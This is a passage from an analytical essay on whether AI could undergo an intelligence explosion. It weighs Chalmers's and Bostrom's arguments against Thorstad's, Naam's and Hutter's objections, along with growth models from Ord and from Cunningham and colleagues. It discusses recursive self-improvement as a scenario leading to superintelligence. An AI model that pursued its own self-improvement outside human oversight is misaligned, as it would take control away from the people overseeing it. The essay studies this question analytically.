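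The best evidence against Naam's worry about detail comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's whole brain. It combined the connectome with a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, and its simulated neurons were very simple and all followed the same rule. When they activated the taste neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of its other predictions. So wiring alone can explain some behaviour surprisingly well. But the team tested feeding and grooming, which are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. Their simulated brain was silent until stimulated, and it did not learn, get hungry or sleep. To count as human-level AI, a human emulation would at least have to learn.

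### Where the two technologies stand

Molecular manufacturing in the broad sense is physically possible, because cells do it. Calculations support the physical possibility of Drexler's stiff machines in a vacuum, and experiments have confirmed a few single steps. Nobody has shown that the steps can be combined into a working factory, so the technology has not reached engineering feasibility, and estimates of its cost or date are based on very little evidence.

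Brain emulation is somewhat further along. It is physically possible if the brain is a mechanical system, as the evidence suggests. Researchers can now scan and trace the whole brain of a fly, and a human brain would need the same kind of work on a vastly larger scale. Modelling is less certain because nobody knows what level of detail is enough. Nobody can build or afford a human emulation yet, and anyone predicting a date for one would have to guess the level of detail it needs.

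Engineers trained general-purpose AI models on conventional chips, without scanning a brain or building anything atom by atom. Chalmers had listed machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to data or an environment, as a separate path to human-level AI, though he wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Lazar recalls that people still commonly described AI in mid-2022 as a patchwork of narrow and brittle skills. By April 2025, he described general-purpose models that produced almost any content a talented human could, and he found it hard to set an upper limit on what the same approach would achieve.

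## The argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

A singularity would require machines far more intelligent than people, so building one that only matched a person would not be enough. Chalmers restated Good's argument that machines would get that far and made its premises explicit, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument then runs:

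1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line carries the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with arguments from brain emulation and from evolution. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, any beings who wonder about it will find that it evolved in their case.

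### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers bases the extension premise on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produced human-level AI, then by definition people could soon improve the method and build a more intelligent system. The only substantive claim is that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to an extendible method.

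Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot be improved to create greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers notes that getting better at conceiving them would not make them geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of the brain. But researchers could run emulations faster, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

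The AI researcher Walsh (2016) objected to this last claim in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. He argued that Chalmers confused the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. A system might learn to recognise speech without being able to improve its own learning algorithm. People, too, can learn a particular skill much more easily than they can learn to learn better.

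The distinction is sound, but it does little to weaken the extension premise, which allows people to make the improvements. Walsh reported that recent advances in AI had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which are examples of people extending a method. His objection matters more for the amplification premise, which requires machines to do the designing.

### From superhuman AI to superintelligence

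Chalmers defends the amplification premise by describing a series of machines. AI₁ is the first superhuman machine, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each machine in the series builds the next, which exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every machine can build such a successor and nothing prevents it, the series reaches superintelligence after enough steps.

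Much of Chalmers's argument is true by definition. If there are superhuman machines, there is a first one, which he calls AI₁. Every machine in the series exceeds its maker because he includes only machines that do, and "absent defeaters" means that the machines use whatever design abilities they have. The main substantive claim is that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could create. The steps must also add up to superintelligence, which he can ensure by treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100.

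The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which sets a minimum size for each step. This answers the formal objection but moves the difficulty to the claim that there is always a next machine. That claim is false if real improvements shrink below δ, because the machines then stop producing successors that qualify.

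Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument only needs the thesis to hold within one class of machines that people can start building, for as many generations as superintelligence requires. It does not have to hold for every possible system or continue to infinity. In 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

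### What proportionality is worth

The outcome depends heavily on the thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, and it passes 100 times that level at the 49th generation. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21, so intelligence never exceeds the starting level by more than about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

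Gains can also shrink more slowly. If each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation's number, the second generation gains 5 percent, the third 3.3 percent and the fourth 2.5 percent.

| Gain per generation | Level after 10 generations | Generations to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 49 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
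| Half the previous gain | 1.21 | never |

In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit but grows far too slowly to matter, so a critic does not have to prove that a ceiling exists.

The number of generations also doesn't determine how long the process takes. If each took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years, longer than Chalmers's "within decades" suggests. He gets the speed from an additional premise, that superhuman machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. If the first generation took two years and each later one worked 10 percent faster than the one before, all 49 would take just under 22 years.

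Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting because human intelligence would eventually rise that far anyway. Chalmers's reply was also about time. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and he answered that this would add 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities. One, G, is self-amplifying, as programming ability might be. The other, H, is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

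For any system x, let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x could give to a system it created. G is self-amplifying for humans if two conditions hold. First, people can create something with more G than they have. Second, among the systems that descend from it, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor. Under these conditions, if the first machine has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, each generation can have at least 1.1 times as much as the last.

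H can grow much more slowly than G. Chalmers requires only that every level of H be reachable with enough G, which he calls loose tracking. If a hundredfold increase in H took a thousandfold increase in G, gains in G of 10 percent per generation would produce it in 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H grew in proportion to G.

This version answers critics who think that intelligence is not a single quantity. It depends on the proportionality thesis, because Chalmers includes the thesis in the definition of "self-amplifying". Someone still has to show that programming ability, or anything else, fits the definition.

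A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley offered a parallel that shows the same difficulty. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers gives three reasons to doubt this. It is far from clear that ordinary training could produce a superteacher, a teacher who is 10 percent better need not have pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the brain might bring diminishing returns. He notes that a believer in an intelligence explosion can say that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects, but this is an empirical claim that does not follow from the form of Good's argument.

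### If design gets harder with the square

Naam tries to show what happens when proportionality fails. Many scientific problems become disproportionately harder as they get bigger. In computational chemistry, he says, even the fastest and crudest approximate methods need computing time that grows with the square of the size of the problem. He supposes that designing intelligence scales the same way, and that the first machine is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. That machine could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The successor could then design a machine only 19 percent more intelligent than itself, and the process would continue with each gain smaller than the last.

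If the team's intelligence is 1, these figures fit the rule Iₙ₊₁ = 2√Iₙ. Successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4, so no later machine can be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grew with intelligence to the power 1.5, the limit would be 8, or four times the first machine. At a power of 1.1 it would be 2,048, about a thousand times the first machine and more than enough for an explosion. Naam recognises this, saying that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. But he takes the exponent of 2 from chemistry by analogy and gives no evidence that it applies to designing intelligence. His calculation also allows each machine only one attempt. Real designers keep working, and several can work together on an inherited design, so progress would not necessarily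 stop at level 4.

Naam also cites Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores designed better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's Law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. The example shows that feedback is not enough for a takeoff. It is weaker evidence about machines that do all the design work, because Intel relied on human engineers, whose brains did not improve with each generation of chips.

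### Scales and upper limits

Whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on how one measures it. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgments of intelligence.

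*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), which agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, shows that the problem also works in reverse. In a world that consisted only of chess, perfect play would set an upper limit on intelligence, say 1. Suppose that the best program's intelligence, I, equals t at time t. It then rises steadily to 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

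He sees a possible limit in the real world too. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and given it a mathematical measure between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but better machines could come closer to it. Taken at face value, this maximum makes an unlimited intelligence explosion impossible.

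A forecast depends on how far below the limit humans are. Hutter doubts that humans are already nearly optimal at achieving goals but says he cannot rule it out. He adds that even on a bounded scale, a tiny advantage might decide who wins a conflict, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. Walsh agrees that nothing suggests humans are close to a limit, but he sees equally little reason to think that any limit must be far above them. Chalmers argues that evolution explored only a small part of a vast space of possible minds, and that it would be extremely surprising if it had come close to the best of them. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement beyond human intelligence, but it is not enough to estimate how much, or how quickly the gains would shrink on the way to the limit.

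Chalmers also argues that even if human thinking is already close to the best possible, faster and more numerous machines might have much the same effect as cleverer ones. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being, he says, would at least be to a human as a human is to a dog, if not as a human is to a mouse.

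Hutter distinguished speed from intelligence in the same symposium. If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with the same information. Chalmers's example of the Manhattan Project illustrates this limit, perhaps better than he intended. The physicists needed huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and they could not have built those in a second however fast they thought.

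### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but questions why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion to follow. He gives five reasons for doubt. Together they are meant to show that defenders of the idea need much stronger arguments than they have given, not that an explosion is impossible.

He begins by noting that growth would have to continue until machines exceeded people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice. Rapid growth often stops well before such a point. A well-known 1960 model fitted past world population growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population that year is a little over eight billion.

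Harris (2024), in *Summary*, condensed Thorstad's paper for an online forum, where several readers replied. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, thought that Thorstad had combined two claims, a takeoff within months and a slower one that still accelerates. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a milder hypothesis, that the economy will grow more than tenfold in a decade. Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26 percent a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but far slower than the growth Thorstad was disputing. These distinctions make some forecasts easier to defend, but they do not help anyone arguing for the human-to-mouse gap, as Chalmers does, although he allows much more time than Bostrom.

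Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's Law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out however capable the researchers are.

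Sevilla answered that growth can accelerate despite strong diminishing returns. If AI can do most economically useful work, part of what it produces can pay for more AI workers, so research effort may grow faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad replied that this was a claim about the economy, not intelligence, and that he had never considered diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, saw little difference between the two, because economists generally attribute long-term growth to technology. Sevilla's argument shows that the eighteenfold fall does not settle the matter. But his conclusion depends on AI being able to replace people in most tasks, and faster economic growth does not by itself produce a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

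Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects mining, factory construction and power generation to resist acceleration. calebp, a reader of Harris's summary, replied that the inputs to AI can replace one another. When data are scarce, researchers can look for algorithms that need less or use computing power to generate more. Thorstad's calculation leaves out such substitutes, so the reply is fair where they exist. But better algorithms cannot make up for a lack of power stations indefinitely, and even a tenfold speed-up falls well short of the gains that an explosion requires.

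Thorstad adds that physical limits will eventually slow any path to better machines. By the time he wrote, the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together made chips harder to cool. Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from the ultimate limits that a vast change could happen before they reach those limits. These positions are compatible, because computers could have far to go in principle even if it is hard to keep improving them at the same speed.

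Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources people put into it. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, computing power increased exponentially while performance improved linearly.

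Whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points of difference between two players multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to propose better measures. They could propose these odds, but they would then have to explain why the odds of winning at chess should track the ability to design machines.

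### Turing and the average human

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that would make the next gain larger. As an example, he says that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

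Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it describes only one moment, while Chalmers needs the thesis to hold over a long series of improvements. That moment was also favourable, because most of the easy discoveries in computing were still available. Second, the comparison shifts from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but still could not have designed a computer.

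Chalmers could reply that he needs only design ability, since his version with G and H does not mention intelligence. Thorstad also considers this reply. The example would then have to show that a small difference in design ability among people produced a large one among their machines, but Turing's computers may have had no design ability. And the difference between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

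Another argument, from a reader called RobertM in the discussion of Harris's summary, is that humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since evolution gave them this ability only recently and as a by-product of other skills. If so, intelligence much greater than theirs should be possible. This supports Chalmers's view that humans are at a point where takeoff can start. It does not show that each step will be as large as the one before, so Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example still applies.

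### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. If the difficulty of adding each unit of intelligence also rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains the same number of units every year. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows by a fixed percentage each year. If the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, a machine that becomes twice as intelligent applies twice the effort at half the difficulty and improves four times as fast, so growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad reports that intelligence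 in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom relied on Moore's Law to argue that the difficulty of improving a system would fall. He supposed that a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considered close to the historical record. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last, so the same effort would have produced larger and larger gains. Thorstad replies that hardware capacity doubled rather than intelligence, and that the research effort behind it had to rise about eighteenfold.

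Bostrom also describes several ways progress might suddenly become easy. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation and run many copies of it, or a program could read the whole Library of Congress or run on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead all the way to superintelligence. People already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom further suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that machines might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then apply that reasoning to themselves. Thorstad thinks these last two suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

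Sevilla's argument is the best available defence of Bostrom's conclusion because it works even if the difficulty of designing better machines rises. Machines that can pay for more machines increase the design effort through their numbers as well as their quality, so the effort can grow faster than the difficulty. The argument supports accelerating growth in principle, but not Bostrom's timetable of 18 months, which depends on the particular rates he chose.

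### What each side has to show

Chalmers classifies the ways an intelligence explosion might fail, and calls those that stop a capacity from amplifying itself "structural obstacles". Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level; people may be unable to create anything smarter than themselves; or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. He replies that designers can improve a machine by more than small steps, because they can also see a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". This would help machines escape from a design that no small change could improve, but it does not show that the leaps would keep getting longer.

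Correlation obstacles arise if one capacity grows explosively but nothing important grows with it. Machines might become ever better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Chalmers answers that a powerful designer could build a system with an ability that the designer itself lacks. A program that was not happy, for example, might still design happy systems. He expects enough correlation to make an explosion interesting but calls the extent of that correlation an open question.

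The remaining failures are defeaters, and Chalmers thinks the motivational ones are the most likely.

According to Chalmers, opponents must state whether they think the case fails at a structural obstacle (and which one), at a correlation obstacle, or because of either kind of defeater. Proponents must argue that no such obstacle or defeater will occur. Thorstad meets the demand on opponents by naming diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits and giving evidence for each. Chalmers asked only that people take the possibility very seriously, and a plausible case may be enough for that. Anyone who forecasts an explosion outright must also show that gains in design ability will stay large for dozens of generations, and neither the Turing example nor Moore's Law shows this.

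## What growth models assume and what measurements show

Chalmers's series of machines leaves open how large each improvement will be and how soon the next will follow. Growth models describe both with an equation that relates the speed of AI progress to the level AI has already reached. A small change in the equation can determine whether progress accelerates or gradually stops. By 2026, AI companies had published enough about their own research for economists to try putting real numbers into such a model.

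### The growth equation

Let A stand for an AI system's capability and Ȧ for the rate at which it rises. The usual equation is

Ȧ = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the possibilities. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, each year's gain is larger than the last, but the percentage gain shrinks. At exactly 1 the percentage gain stays constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage gain keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

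The table shows what this means for a system that starts at level 1, improving at 10 percent a year.

| r | Type of growth | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | quadratic | 180 | 19,980 |
| 1 | exponential | 46 | 138 |
| 1½ | hyperbolic | 18 | just under 20 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 9.9 | just under 10 |

All four systems start out improving at the same rate, so someone watching the first year would have trouble telling them apart.

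Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A hyperbolic model may still describe much of the rise before some limit slows it, just as an exponential describes the early spread of a disease, before there are few people left to infect.

### Deriving r from a model of research

Many writers build up the exponent from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

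Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The term β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If L stays constant, β keeps growth below exponential. Jones thought technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it let the population grow too.

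AI could supply researchers in a different way. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = C · A, where C is the computing power available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, everything before the last term is constant, so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, r would be 1.2 with a β of 0.5 and 0.8 with a β of 0.9.

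This is the formal version of Sevilla's reply to Thorstad. The fall in semiconductor research productivity is evidence that β is positive, but not that it is larger than λ.

Ord points out that these models describe efficiency rather than intelligence. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a researcher who is no cleverer than before, so he suggests calling the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He considers this explosion something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Chalmers's argument depends on that process, but the models don't describe it.

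### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When the equation contains a power of A, any growth faster than exponential leads to a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which A becomes infinite. Ord shows that other equations behave differently. His main example is Ȧ = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A grows faster than exponentially. But log A grows only exponentially, so A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁰²⁴ after ten.

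The general test is to add up the time each small gain takes. With Ȧ = A² and a starting level of 1, the times for all the gains up to infinity total one unit. With Ȧ = A log A, the total is infinite.

Ord thinks the A log A equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. He later found that Kurzweil had suggested the same equation in 2003 for much the same reason, and had preferred it because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of such equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach a singularity, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push progress out of that range.

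The range becomes much wider once a model includes the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If every generation takes some minimum time, only a finite number can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are.

A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations lasting ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would fit into one year, but generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period. The gains only have to add up without limit, so a gain of one unit per generation is enough. Yudkowsky's calculation, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, satisfies both conditions. Ord traces that argument to a 1985 paper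 by Ray Solomonoff and finds it instructive but impractical, partly because factories need time to produce a new generation of chips.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but that would improve only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades.

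An invented example shows the effect of a minimum development time. Suppose each generation of AI is 50 percent more capable than the last, the first takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into 60 months. If the minimum is one month, each generation after the twelfth takes one month. The twelfth is finished at about month 56, when capability is 130 times its starting level. Capability then grows exponentially, by a factor of 130 a year.

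If a real explosion happens, Ord expects it to follow a similar course. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, continue exponentially at a faster rate for a time, and then level off as capability approached some limit. Even without an explosion, AI that made research a steady ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could itself be dangerous.

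His results also limit what measurements can establish, because whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole future course of the equation, and data cover only part of it. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would look explosive, but A would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued.

Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This is the system's "time horizon", which Ord compares to the average time between a machine's failures. A system that stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at anything else the test left out.

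### Adding up the feedback loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would reach a self-sustaining acceleration, a less extreme outcome than a singularity. Progress would then speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

The basic model has two feedback loops. Both involve algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. In the first loop, the present level of efficiency makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, greater efficiency produces more capable AI models, which help find further improvements.

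The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

In an invented example, a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly makes improvement 0.4 percent faster. It also makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability makes improvement 0.8 percent faster. The loop through capability has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the total to 0.8 when added to the direct effect. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers its percentage growth rate by about 13 percent, so progress slows unless people add more labour or chips. If models become twice as useful to researchers, the effect of capability on improvement rises from 0.8 to 1.6,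 and the total rises to 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 15 percent.

If the elasticities never changed, the total would equal r in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, so acceleration might last only for a while. A total above 1 doesn't imply a singularity either. Ord's A log A equation has a total above 1 whenever A is above 1, yet it produces no singularity.

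### Where 15 percent and 9 percent come from

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three factors whose product must be greater than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 percent increase in research effort.

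One estimate of the return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency has grown at about the same rate as the resources used to improve it. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the computing power for experiments.

To estimate how capability responds to better algorithms, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training computing power doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

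The third factor is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The other two factors multiply to 6.5, so for the product of all three to exceed 1, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least that much more productive.

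For comparison, they estimate the actual recent effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no overall boost at the start of that period, and for the end they use the fourfold boost that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To reach 15 percent per point, the boost would need to have been more than ninefold.

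They believe the engineers very probably overestimated the boost. The boost also applied to engineering, which is only part of research. Both problems suggest that the true average was below 9 percent. But an average over 16 points doesn't show change within the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

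The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study of the main stage of training. A 2026 estimate put algorithmic progress across the whole development process at tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs were growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

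The same paper offers another way to estimate the missing factor, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers by the value of greater capability relative to having more of those workers. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. At 30 percent, reaching the threshold would require spending just over half of all research money on running AI workers, and at 15 percent even spending all of it would not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these data are out of date, and companies publish almost nothing about the spending share.

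The calculation also leaves out the larger loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach, though that loop would run more slowly.

### Computing power, experiments and data

The second loop can weaken if research runs short of something AI labour can't replace, such as computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training of products and the rest for experiments. If a company automated its researchers without buying more chips, vast numbers of those AI researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

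How much a fixed supply of computing power limits research depends on how well labour can substitute for it. Suppose the two start out equal, then labour rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If research effort is the square root of their product, it rises about 32-fold. If it is twice their product divided by their sum, it never doubles, no matter how much labour grows.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to find out which case is closer to the truth. In one version of their model, labour and computing power substituted easily for each other. In another, which accounted for experiments growing along with AI models, each was of little use without the other. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. Anson Ho and Whitfill argued the same year that only experiments could settle the question.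 For example, companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, and it would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the staff or twice the chips.

Better algorithms may also need larger models to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If computing power is fixed at 100, better algorithms can raise capability only to 10,000. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look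 for other kinds of algorithms.

Researchers are just as divided over how much data limits progress. Beren Millidge has argued that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, which would make data a serious limit. Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress helps models make better use of the data they have. AI systems may also be able to produce some training data themselves, such as problems with answers that a computer can check.

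Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies within training, because AI may remove almost all the work from one stage and leave another requiring as much as before. Some parts can also improve only by a limited amount. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easily automated parts have little room left to improve.

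*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but can't run a test any faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, as in a digital field, and in 902 units when each test took 100, as in a field that needs physical experiments.

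The simulation rules out much of what intelligence might do, because agents can't use it to design quicker tests or learn more from each one. The conclusion that intelligence brings only a limited speed-up therefore follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. But the comparison shows that slow tests can hold back even a brilliant researcher. AI research lies between the two cases, since many tests of code finish in seconds while training a large model takes much longer.

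### Getting better at AI research only

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient without improving nearly as fast at running a business or treating patients.

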